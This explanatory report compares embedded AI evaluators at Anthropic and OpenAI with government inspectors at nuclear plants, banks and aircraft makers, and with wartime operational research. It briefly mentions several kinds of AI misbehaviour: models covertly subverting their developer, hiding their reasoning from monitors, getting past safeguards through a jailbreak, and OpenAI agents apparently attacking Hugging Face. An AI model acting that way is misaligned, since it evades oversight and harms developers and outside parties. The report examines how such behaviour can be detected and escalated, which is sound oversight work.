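| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
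| Transluce | OpenAI | Review OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analyse models' internal workings during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

None of these organisations is a government body, and neither company has announced that its embedded evaluators include government employees. CAISI and UK AISI still test models from outside the companies.

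OpenAI's arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but notes that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the promise.

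The restrictions affect speed as well as depth. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before continuing a conversation started by an employee whom the company has not approved in advance. This could delay a warning from an engineer who notices something alarming late in a training run. None of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages, a restriction that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained about in the NPR article carried by HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI answered that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

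### Who chooses and who pays

The companies pick their own evaluators, and Anthropic pays for Accenture's work. Each of the two expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic said the work was urgent, but that in the long run funding should come from pooled or government sources, AFP reported. Accenture also helps sell Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, a conflict of interest that neither company's press release addressed, according to NPR.

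On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. They wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with frontier companies and to receive no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture's sales work seems hard to reconcile with the first condition.

METR takes no payment from AI companies, but its independence has limits too. It has acknowledged that it has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, because they give it free use of their models and access to unreleased ones. Some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who has worked on nuclear systems and for the British government, told NPR that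 people with the right expertise will probably have met during their careers. In a field of a few dozen organisations, a ban on all ties would leave very few evaluators.

Payment and friendship should worry readers most when an evaluator finds no problems at a company. If METR reports a weakness in Anthropic's monitoring, engineers can reproduce it, so nobody needs to trust METR. A report that finds no problems depends much more on the evaluators' judgement and on how hard they looked.

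OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening is reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models, but a company could use the same power to keep out critics. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal requirement would change this.

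### When access produces evidence

Another objection, summed up in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), is that an evaluator with full access may still not know whether a model is safe, because the available tests are poor. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the specific settings of a test. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

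Access produces evidence about questions that have a checkable answer, such as whether a monitor catches a planted violation. It helps less with a question like whether AI is speeding up a company's research to a dangerous degree. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, addressed that question and reported that much of the evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

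Readers of that report cannot settle the matter themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and state which findings depended on hidden material. The public therefore knows how much evidence is missing from the report, which it does not know for tests under Executive Order 14409.

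The redactions matter less for a deployment decision, since the managers who decide can read the full version, but they matter a great deal if the public is supposed to pressure a company that ignores a warning.

### Seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators should settle before the work begins. Their paper focuses on risks from a company's own use of its models, but most of the questions also apply to a release.

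| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Monitoring of internal agents; agents' permissions and security controls; alignment | All three at least |
| How to gather information | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as internal risk assessors or senior alignment researchers |
| How long | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| When | Ad hoc, periodic, after certain events, or unannounced | Periodic and event-based reviews until continuous work is possible |
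| On what terms | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree all four beforehand |
| What to publish | Nothing, a bare statement, a summary or a detailed report | Detailed reports at least every three months |
| Where to escalate | Nowhere, a senior employee, an oversight body, a government | Senior employee, then the board; government for serious concerns that remain unresolved |

A fixed review period lets a company plan its staff's time, but evaluators may run out of days just as they find something. The work at OpenAI went from two days to six only because the company agreed. A flexible review continues until the evaluators have completed an agreed set of tests, perhaps with an upper limit. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous work because a developer's models, tools and monitoring change so often that last month's conclusions may no longer hold. Continuous work needs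 more staff, and evaluators who share an office with the people they assess may become too lenient. Colleagues who stay outside the company can review their findings to check for this.

Periodic reviews suit slow-moving risks better than sudden jumps in capability. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview 42 days after its staff first got the model. If reviews had begun every 91 days, on a schedule unrelated to Anthropic's plans, the chance of one starting within those 42 days would have been about 46 per cent. An event-based review would have started when early tests alarmed the staff, if Anthropic had told the evaluators.

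The weakness of event-based reviews is that often only the company can see the trigger. Unannounced visits avoid this problem and show ordinary practice more accurately, but they are hard to organise at a company that must first vet visitors and prepare secure laptops for them. Evaluators who are already in the building need no notice and can see many triggers themselves, so continuous work removes most of the problem.

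Developers fear that evaluators will carry ideas to a competitor or overhear things unrelated to their task. The precautions in the GovAI paper include company-managed laptops, logs of what evaluators open, limits on taking notes out of the building, and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a rival. An evaluator under such terms may be less of a risk than an employee, who can often move to a rival directly. It is harder to protect secrets without letting the company hide its faults. Charnock and colleagues would allow redactions of sensitive information but not of findings that are merely unfavourable.

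The GovAI paper gives four options for disclosure, ranging from secrecy to a detailed report with evidence. Some agreements might also let a company withdraw before publication, leaving only a statement that a review took place. Companies would be more willing to join on those terms, but they could then withhold the most important findings.

Reuters reports that Anthropic now sorts its evaluators into three tiers. First-tier evaluators, such as SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The third tier, which includes METR, adds employee-like access. Days before Anthropic announced the tiers, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, so the evaluators seem to have won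 some concessions by bargaining.

Transluce has editorial control over its report on OpenAI, but it is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those include models that OpenAI may release later, so Transluce could warn the company about one of them but not the public.

A report every three months is too slow to inform most releases. OpenAI released a new flagship model about every ten weeks in the second half of 2026. Evaluators therefore have to use private reports to inform most releases, and the effect of those reports depends on who receives them.

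**Escalation.** Even if evaluators report a danger on the day they find it, the developer can fail to act. One of Gyges's three objections to METR is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Charnock and colleagues propose that each developer make one senior employee formally responsible for reviewing the findings and overseeing the response. If that person plays a finding down or lacks the power to act, the evaluators could go to the board or a similar body. The company would also publish which recommendations it accepts and report on its progress.

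Under Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, disputes about access or redactions go to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and will give it the complete findings. The published terms set no deadline for a reply and don't oblige the committee to act. Requiring a named person to answer an urgent warning in writing within, say, two days would ensure that someone reads the finding promptly, while leaving the decision with the company.

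As a last step, evaluators could send a largely unredacted report to a government body named in the agreement. Charnock and colleagues reserve this for serious cases in which the company's own procedures have failed. Waiting for those procedures may be too slow when a model has a dangerous hacking ability, because a dispute that goes to a manager and then a board could take longer than the weeks left before launch. Telling the government at the same time as the senior employee would avoid that delay, but it would make companies more nervous about the arrangement.

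### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research's project at OpenAI is narrower than GovAI's proposal. Over four months, Apollo's team will test four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes. "Subversion" here means covertly working against the developer's intentions.

1. Training did not reward the model for subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
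4. If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and a second on the other three. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide training checkpoints and data, records of changes made during training, flagged behaviour, and researchers who can explain this material.

The fourth claim supports the two before it. If a model can hide its reasoning, a clean test result and a clean record of internal use are both much weaker evidence. It would therefore matter if the fourth claim failed, even if Apollo found no subversion.

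A specific claim is easier to connect to a decision than a general review is. OpenAI could, for example, commit in advance not to release a model if evaluators find the third claim false. Nothing published about the project suggests that it has done so. But evaluators testing four claims may miss a problem that none of the claims covers. GovAI's continuous reviews are meant to allow for unexpected findings, although a team with a broad task and no agreed standard may struggle to say when a finding is serious enough to stop a launch. The two designs could be combined, with fixed claims tested for each release and a standing team looking for other problems.

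Apollo Research argues that an independent evaluator can read sensitive material and publish only its conclusion, which makes the developer's claim credible without revealing secrets. It also concedes that developers know far more about their own training than an outsider can. An outside group can partly make up for this by specialising in scheming and studying it at several companies. This works only if more than one company gives it access.

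Apollo's terms could add a delay. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so. The rule applies only to publication. It protects OpenAI from rumours but gives the company some control over testimony against it.

### What government staff would add and cost

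A government employee with a security clearance could recognise dangers that neither the company nor a non-profit can judge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers outside assessment especially helpful in classified areas, where developers may lack the necessary data or expertise. Anthropic, for example, built its nuclear classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration. An official on site could have tried sensitive questions on each new checkpoint without first writing a version that Anthropic's staff were allowed to read.

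Officials can also reach people with legal powers more quickly. In the Fable 5 case, a CAISI employee at Anthropic could have checked Amazon's jailbreak for the Treasury Secretary overnight. CAISI can't forbid a release, so its staff would add direct contact with the government but no new authority. The European Commission would also bring legal powers, but it is not known to have used them to evaluate a model.

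The first drawback is legal risk, because information that a company gives to an outside evaluator can end up in court. Charnock and colleagues cite the bank Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. The risk would probably be greater if the evaluators were government officials, because a government may use what its staff learn to investigate or sue. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's lawyers would be unlikely to want state officials working beside the engineers involved.

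Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves around any evaluator, or move sensitive discussions out of the evaluator's reach. An official with a duty to report wrongdoing would presumably make this worse, and embedded evaluation would then lose informal conversations, one of its main advantages. Developers might also suspect that an intelligence agency wanted their models for its own operations.

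CAISI could not afford to place many evaluators inside companies. Placing six at each of the five companies that have signed testing agreements would take 30 people. The Institute for Progress estimates that a technical employee costs $350,000 a year, so 30 would cost $10.5 million, slightly more than CAISI's entire $10 million budget.

A cheaper arrangement would leave the daily work to independent evaluators and give each company one official with a security clearance as a contact. The evaluators would send that official urgent findings about weapons or hacking, with the exact prompts, and share the rest only with the company. Companies and their staff would have less to fear because the government would learn less. But the government would depend on the evaluators to recognise urgent findings, and they may miss one when the reason for alarm is classified.

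No release is publicly known to have changed because of an embedded evaluator's finding. The pilots examined monitoring and a past attack rather than a pending release, and the teams that arrived in the autumn have had little time to influence one.

### The dated chain

| Case | Who found what | Who was told | Who decided | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal monitoring | METR, March 2026: several unknown weaknesses | Anthropic; some supporting context is not public | Anthropic; METR's report describes no formal escalation procedure | Anthropic acted quickly on some serious findings |
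| Attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI, 20 July: its agents were probably responsible; METR and Redwood Research, July and August: the agents' behaviour and motives | OpenAI, in drafts; the public, 26 August | OpenAI | OpenAI temporarily slowed model development; the part played by the outside report is not public |
| AI's effect on research at Anthropic | METR, October: conclusions about risk; most of the key evidence is not public | Anthropic, before publication; the public, 5 November | No deployment decision on record | No change on record |
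| First embedded assessments at OpenAI | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, announced 16 November: no findings known by early December | Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI | Results on internal-only models in Transluce's assessment will not be public |

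## Government inspectors stationed at nuclear plants, banks and aircraft makers

None of the evaluators who began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 works for a government. In other industries, public officials have worked inside private companies for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at power plants, and US bank regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) instead lets aircraft makers' employees do much of its checking.

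### Why the NRC moved inspectors into the plants

In the early 1970s, federal inspectors travelled to nuclear plants from five regional offices. They spent about a quarter of their time on site, according to GAO's *Is It Working* (1979). On site, they mostly read documents. *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program* (Greher, Thompson and Slider, 1980) estimates that regional inspectors spent roughly a fifth of their on-site time watching people work.

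From 1974 to 1976 the government tried basing two inspectors near a total of four nuclear sites. They spent more time at the plants and knew them better, so in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided to place inspectors at the sites full-time. It expected to more than double inspectors' time on site for 30 per cent more money. The first of these resident inspectors started in 1978. After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, the NRC raised the minimum at most sites to two. By 1981 every operating plant had residents, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

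Early resident inspectors spent 53 per cent of their working time on inspections and investigations, compared with 29 per cent for regional inspectors. They could also respond faster. When one reactor shut down late at night, the resident inspector drove back to the plant and told headquarters there was no serious problem.

Greher and colleagues wrote for the NRC, which had an interest in the programme's success, and they did not measure the programme's effect on accidents. Plant operators liked having residents but would not say that residents made plants safer. The programme also took experienced staff from the regional offices, and a new inspector needed 18 to 24 months of training to become a senior resident. CAISI would face a similar problem if it moved its few experts into companies. The NRC has about 150 residents, and the Institute for Progress calculates that CAISI's funding could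 pay for less than a third as many people.

### Access by right

A federal regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, gives resident inspectors at nuclear plants "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular plant employees, once they have identified themselves and met the security and radiation rules. The plant must give them a rent-free office where nobody can see or overhear them. Plant staff may not tell colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

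Resident inspectors at nuclear plants visit the control room, watch repairs and tests, and read the plant's records of faults. Employees can bring safety concerns directly to them. Apollo Research's team at OpenAI is less free to hear from staff.

At least one inspector should normally cover the site every weekday. The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) also requires inspectors to spend a combined 50 hours a year there at night, at weekends or on holidays, at times the plant can't easily predict. Even so, they see only a small sample of what happens at a plant.

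### A fast warning and a slow grade

A resident inspector who sees an unsafe practice must tell the plant immediately, even if stopping it means the NRC loses evidence it could have used to punish the operator. Inspectors are also supposed to keep the plant informed as they work, so that there are no surprises at their closing meeting.

Grading the problem takes much longer. The NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) uses four colours, based mainly on how much a failure by the operator raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core:

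| Grade | Added chance of core damage per year |
|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | Above that, up to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | Above that, up to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose bad maintenance disables a pump, which adds risk at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per year until the pump is fixed. A 30-day outage adds about 8 in a million, which is graded White, and a 60-day outage adds about 16 in a million, which is graded Yellow. The calculation includes the time before anyone noticed the fault, so an operator that fails to look for faults risks a worse grade. The EU and state deadlines for reporting AI incidents create no such incentive to look.

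The inspector makes the first assessment. If a finding looks worse than Green, a review board normally discusses it, and a panel then decides on a preliminary grade. The NRC aims to issue the final grade within 255 days of identifying the problem. White, Yellow and Red findings generally lead to extra inspections. Minor problems go to the plant's own repair system, and the NRC does not track them individually.

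The NRC can order a reactor to shut down, although its resident inspectors cannot. On 31 March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to close, about a week after receiving an allegation that control-room operators were sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed shut for two years. Resident inspectors had worked at every operating plant for years before the order, so their presence had not prevented the problem. But the agency did not need to calculate a grade before ordering the closure.

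### Ten years at one plant

Congress worried from the start that inspectors would grow too close to the people they inspected. The trial had produced no clear evidence of this, but when Greher and colleagues reported, the NRC team set up to check inspectors' objectivity had not yet tested that objectivity directly.

The NRC discourages resident inspectors from joining social activities with plant employees and makes them disclose existing relationships. It also limits their time at one site, and on 1 July 2026 the maximum for reactor inspectors rose from seven years to ten. A promotion at the same plant does not restart the count. An inspector should normally not return to the same plant, though a regional administrator can allow it after at least four years elsewhere. To protect objectivity, NRC rules (2026) require residents at nuclear fuel facilities, whose limit also rose to ten years,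 to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site.

The longer limit preserves knowledge of the plant but gives personal ties more time to develop. In March the NRC (2026) also approved changes that it expected to reduce routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, while keeping at least two residents at each operating plant. Regional teams will visit less, so more will depend on the residents' judgement.

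### How bank examiners get information

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has examiners working full-time at the largest ones. The Federal Reserve does the same at the big financial groups it supervises. By law, OCC examiners can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. Charnock and colleagues cite these powers as a precedent for embedded evaluation at AI companies.

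Inspectors stationed at a bank read its risk reports, board papers and internal audits, meet its managers, and ask for data when something looks wrong. They also examine particular areas in depth, such as a trading desk or a type of loan. Banks can give their regulators legally privileged documents without losing the right to withhold them from others in court. A similar law for AI evaluators would reduce developers' fear that anything they show an outsider might later reach a plaintiff.

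Examiners still depend on bank staff to tell them which documents matter, and this gives them a reason to stay on good terms.

### The evidence on capture

Regulatory capture occurs when officials come to serve the interests of the industry they supervise. In 2009 William Dudley, president of the New York Federal Reserve, asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, to examine why its supervisors had failed to prevent the financial crisis. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) drew on interviews with New York Fed staff. Many thought supervisors had deferred too much to the banks and not pressed hard when they found problems. One employee reported that within three weeks of starting the job, they had seen capture set in.

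Beim also criticised the New York Fed's internal culture, in which staff were afraid to contradict their superiors and the search for consensus could weaken a finding before it reached anyone who could act on it. Examiners gain little by reporting a problem quickly if several layers of managers then soften the report.

The interviews are good evidence of how supervisors saw their workplace, but they don't show how much deference came from being stationed at a bank. Beim had no comparison group of examiners who worked elsewhere, and people looking back on a crisis may exaggerate the warnings they would have given.

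*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) had a better design for testing whether it matters who examines a bank. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered American banks, on a schedule of 12 or 18 months that neither side chooses, so the ratings each gave the same bank could be compared. Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors. Banks also reported worse loans under federal examination, so the change of examiner affected the information banks supplied as well as their ratings. Bank failures were more common where state supervisors were more lenient.

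This supports adding a second reviewer, but it is only indirect evidence for rotating individual inspectors. The study compared agencies, mostly at smaller banks without permanent teams of examiners. It attributed the gap partly to state supervisors' concern for the local economy and found no evidence that they were seeking jobs at the banks.

Rotating inspectors does not guarantee action either. The OCC normally moves the head examiner at a large bank after about five years. Its 2017 review of its own supervision of Wells Fargo found that the bank's head examiner discussed more than 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices with a senior executive in January 2010, but it found no record that examiners then investigated the cause. The OCC had access, information and legal power, but regulators did not fine the bank until September 2016, more than six years later, for employees' opening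 of accounts without customers' permission.

### When the manufacturer's employees act for the regulator

Aircraft makers know their designs better than the FAA does, and the agency has long relied on their engineers to check that parts meet its rules. Under the system in use since 2009, the FAA authorises a unit inside the company to do these checks, and the company selects and pays the unit's members. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that doing all the work itself would take the agency about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Roughly 45 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who did these checks.

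Boeing designed the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down automatically. At first it worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but in 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds and let it move the tail surface about four times as far. A fault in a single sensor could now trigger MCAS repeatedly. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people.

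The official inquiries found several points where information had stopped:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. The House transportation committee's 2020 report found that Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of this test but did not tell the agency.
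- In 2013 Boeing staff discussed describing MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training.
- FAA test pilots knew about the 2016 extension. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that key FAA certification engineers, and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed, did not.

Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted one of them. But deception does not explain the last item on the list, because part of the FAA had that information and it did not reach the colleagues who needed it. An international panel of aviation regulators also found in 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, which made the whole system hard to judge.

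The FAA was slow to act even after it had its own evidence of the danger. In December 2018, after the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA had already told pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and later than many other countries.

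In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the company employees who act on the agency's behalf, set penalties for managers who interfere with those employees, and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

### What carries over to AI developers

The NRC's rules on access and the separation of immediate warnings from formal grades would transfer to an AI company with few changes. An official who finds a jailbreak could give the engineers the exact prompts that afternoon, while colleagues elsewhere decide how serious it is. Those colleagues would also protect against regulatory capture better than rotation alone, because an inspector can begin deferring to the company within three weeks, long before a ten-year rotation limit applies.

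The NRC's timetable would be too slow for frontier AI. At OpenAI's recent pace, a grade that took 255 days would arrive after three more flagship launches. The NRC's colour scale also depends on detailed models of how reactor parts fail. No one has comparable figures for how much a jailbreak raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe, so an AI scale would have to be based on what the model can be shown to do.

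A reactor's design changes slowly, so a resident inspector's knowledge of it stays useful for years. At an AI company, models and tools can change every week, though knowing which engineer runs the monitoring or who can stop a training run stays useful longer. Shorter tours of perhaps two years would therefore lose less useful knowledge than they would at a nuclear plant.

AI developers, like Boeing, rely on their own employees for most safety testing. The 737 MAX suggests that developers should tell everyone who tested a model about every significant change made to it afterwards. For example, a later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview outperformed the one that UK AISI had first tested. Someone also has to collect the findings in one place, or a company's hacking experts and its release managers may each know only part of the problem.

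Legal power is the hardest feature to copy. Plant managers listen to a resident inspector partly because the NRC can close the plant, whereas CAISI could only advise. The European Commission can restrict a model, but it has no inspectors stationed at developers. The Wells Fargo and MAX cases show that regulators with such powers may hesitate to use them, so a new law would also need to specify who must respond to an urgent finding and by when.

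### The dated chain

| Case | Who found what | Who was told | Who decided | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peach Bottom | Operators allegedly asleep on duty, 1987 | NRC, about a week before the order | NRC, 31 March 1987 | Plant shut for two years |
| Wells Fargo | More than 700 complaints about sales practices, known to the OCC by January 2010 | A senior executive at the bank, January 2010 | OCC and other regulators, September 2016 | Fines; no earlier investigation of the cause on record |
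| 737 MAX, before certification | Boeing test pilot, 2012: slow response to an MCAS fault | Boeing staff, including some authorised to act for the FAA; the FAA itself was not told | FAA certified the plane in March 2017 | No change on record because of the test |
| 737 MAX, after the first crash | FAA analysts, December 2018: about 15 more fatal crashes possible without a fix | FAA managers; exact dates not established here | FAA let the plane fly, then grounded it on 13 March 2019 | Worldwide grounding and redesigned software |

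## Radar and operational research in the Second World War

Radar finds aircraft by sending out radio waves and picking up the echoes. The British scientists who helped to introduce it in the 1930s and the officers they advised both wanted to stop German bombers. This made their relationship easier than the one bank examiners and nuclear inspectors have with the organisations they watch, which may have something to hide. Britain and the United States built several organisations to get inventions such as radar, and evidence about how well they worked, to the people running the war. Some of these organisations were very quick, but the most famous example of their work, a change in the depth at which bombs exploded under water, took longer than popular accounts suggest.

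### The Tizard Committee

*The Strategy of the Boffins* (Cortes, 2026) recounts that fighters intercepted only two of every five attacking aircraft in the Royal Air Force's exercises of 1934. Observers on the coast saw or heard modern bombers too late for fighters to reach them. At the end of that year the Air Ministry set up a small committee of scientists under Henry Tizard, a chemist who had flown in the First World War. The RAF had previously consulted civilians about equipment but not about tactics. The committee could only make recommendations, but it could examine every part of air defence.

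Robert Watson-Watt, a radio engineer, and his colleague Arnold Wilkins calculated for the committee that a proposed "death ray" was impractical, and suggested detecting aircraft by radio instead. Hugh Dowding, the senior officer responsible for research, would not release £10,000 without evidence that the idea worked. Watson-Watt provided that evidence on 26 February 1935, in what the University of Edinburgh (2024) calls the Daventry Experiment. By the end of July his team could detect aircraft 39 miles away, according to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963). In December, about ten months after the demonstration, Parliament approved £60,000 for the first five radar stations.

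Dowding asked for one cheap test before spending a little money on radar, and ministers asked for better results before spending more. Watson-Watt preferred equipment that was good enough now to better equipment that would arrive too late, a preference he called "the cult of the imperfect".

Frederick Lindemann, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, wanted more money for infrared detection and for mines hung in the air. By the summer of 1936 his colleagues on the committee were so exasperated that several resigned, and the Air Ministry re-formed the committee without him. This saved time because Lindemann's projects were far from ready, but removing a dissenter to speed up a decision is risky because the dissenter may be right.

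### Rehearsing at Biggin Hill

Detecting a bomber is useful only if a fighter can reach it. In 1936, Tizard prompted a team of RAF officers and a scientist, B. G. Dickins, to start working out at Biggin Hill, south of London, how controllers on the ground could use radar to direct pilots. The first radar station was not yet working, so they must have practised with positions from some other source. They tried each manoeuvre repeatedly to find the most efficient version.

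Tizard contributed a quick method for choosing a fighter's course, the "Tizzy angle". The controller draws a line on the map from the fighter to the bomber and measures the angle between that line and the bomber's course. The fighter then flies at the same angle to the line, on the same side of it. The line and the two courses form a triangle with two equal sides, so aircraft flying at the same speed reach the far corner together. If they start 40 miles apart and the angle is 30 degrees, each flies

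20 / cos 30° ≈ 23 miles,

which takes about five and a half minutes at 250 miles per hour. A faster fighter arrives first and can wait. If the bomber turns, the controller draws a new triangle.

Cortes writes that by the end of 1936 the RAF was confident of intercepting 90 per cent of daylight raids in which the bombers stayed at a constant height. Real bombers could change height, so this figure is not directly comparable with the two in five of 1934. Still, the method spread throughout Fighter Command, and the Air Ministry later credited it with winning the Battle of Britain. It had limits in that battle too, because the coastal stations could not follow aircraft inland, where human observers took over, and were too inaccurate to bring a pilot within sight of a bomber at night.

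The trials lasted up to two years, while engineers developed the equipment and built the stations. So when five stations began continuous operation in September 1938, during the Munich crisis, controllers already had a method for using them. Scientists were still improving the handling of the data. During that year's exercises, a small team under E. C. Williams found that the stations measured distance well but direction badly. The best way to locate an aircraft was to draw a circle around each of two stations, with the measured distance as its radius, and see where the circles crossed. Circles around two coastal stations cross once at sea and once inland, so it was usually obvious which crossing was right.

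### The Sunday Soviets

According to the University of Manchester's *Telecommunications Research Establishment (T.R.E)*, the radar researchers moved several times, became the Telecommunications Research Establishment (TRE), and settled in Malvern, in the west of England, around May 1942. TRE's head, A. P. Rowe, had been secretary of the Tizard Committee. On Sundays he held informal meetings with senior RAF officers, officials, sometimes ministers, and TRE scientists, including junior ones. People called these meetings the "Sunday Soviets" because everyone was supposed to speak as an equal.

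Rowe set rank aside for a practical reason. A senior officer knew what was going wrong over Germany, but the person who knew whether a new circuit could help might be 25 years old and several grades below anyone who normally met that officer. If they had communicated through their superiors, each question and answer would have taken days and lost detail on the way.

Histories of the bombing radar H2S usually trace it to a Soviet on 26 October 1941, attended by Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell and Churchill's adviser in government. Those present discussed how crews could find towns beyond the roughly 300-mile range of navigation systems that relied on ground stations. TRE's scientists decided to test whether an airborne radar could tell a town from open country. On 1 November they flew with a modified night-fighter set and found that it could.

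The meeting quickly led to an experiment, but adoption took longer. Several squadrons of Pathfinders, the crews who marked targets for other bombers, had H2S by the end of 1942, more than a year later. Informal talk removes delays in explaining a problem and agreeing on a test, but it does little to speed up manufacturing or settle disputes over who gets scarce equipment.

### The Radiation Laboratory

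In September 1940 a British mission organised by Tizard took the cavity magnetron to the United States. Its powerful short radio waves made it possible to build radar sets small and precise enough for aircraft. That autumn the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened the Radiation Laboratory to develop the magnetron. The National Defense Research Committee, a federal body led by civilian scientists, funded the laboratory. Because the committee had its own funds, the laboratory could begin work on a device before the army or navy had formally asked for it.

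In September 1943 the Radiation Laboratory opened a branch at Malvern beside TRE, with about 100 staff. *British Branch of the Radiation Laboratory* describes how civilian scientists and engineers accompanied experimental equipment into combat zones, fixed faults there, and reported back to the laboratories that had developed it. Squadrons could therefore show a faulty set to someone who understood its design.

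People who build a device are not the best judges of whether it is worth having. The RAF's analysts worked closely with TRE but resisted a tendency to become a "sales agency" for its inventions.

### Analysts inside the command

Those analysts belonged to operational research sections, groups of scientists who studied how well military operations were going and how to improve them. The first grew out of the Bawdsey radar station and joined Fighter Command's headquarters in September 1939. Coastal Command, which protected shipping from the air, got a section in June 1941 under the physicist Patrick Blackett, a former member of the Tizard Committee. The section never had more than about 25 members. Lancaster University lists physicists, mathematicians, communications experts, physiologists and biologists among them.

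Blackett described how operational research should be organised in a 1941 note, which the Air Ministry reprinted. He wrote that analysts should work in or near the operations room because they needed signals, track charts and combat reports that were too secret to send to an outside laboratory. They should collect the facts first, since operational staff often did not know what their own forces were achieving. They should also put numbers on disputed questions, to avoid running the war by "gusts of emotion".

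In one of his examples, engineers calculate that weapon A is 50 per cent better than weapon B, but in action A scores two successes and B four. If the engineers were right and the forces used both weapons equally often, each success would have a 40 per cent chance of belonging to B. B would then get at least four of the six successes about 18 per cent of the time, so the result justifies collecting more data but not scrapping A. People who test AI models on ten attempts at a task face the same difficulty.

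The head of an operational research section had direct access to the commander-in-chief. This mattered because his civilian grade was equivalent to a wing commander's, below that of the officers who ran the other branches. He advised the officers, who made the decisions. Harold Larnder, who led Coastal Command's section in 1943, compared the section to a court jester, who could tell the king things that nobody else could. He also told his analysts to consult the officers concerned while drafting a report, so that few objections would remain when it reached the commander.

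In 1943 Fighter Command's analysts moved from headquarters to Garston, near Watford, and the distance soon made their work worse. No analyst attended the meeting where Coastal Command decided to develop a 600-pound bomb. According to the Air Ministry's history, that decision was almost certainly a mistake.

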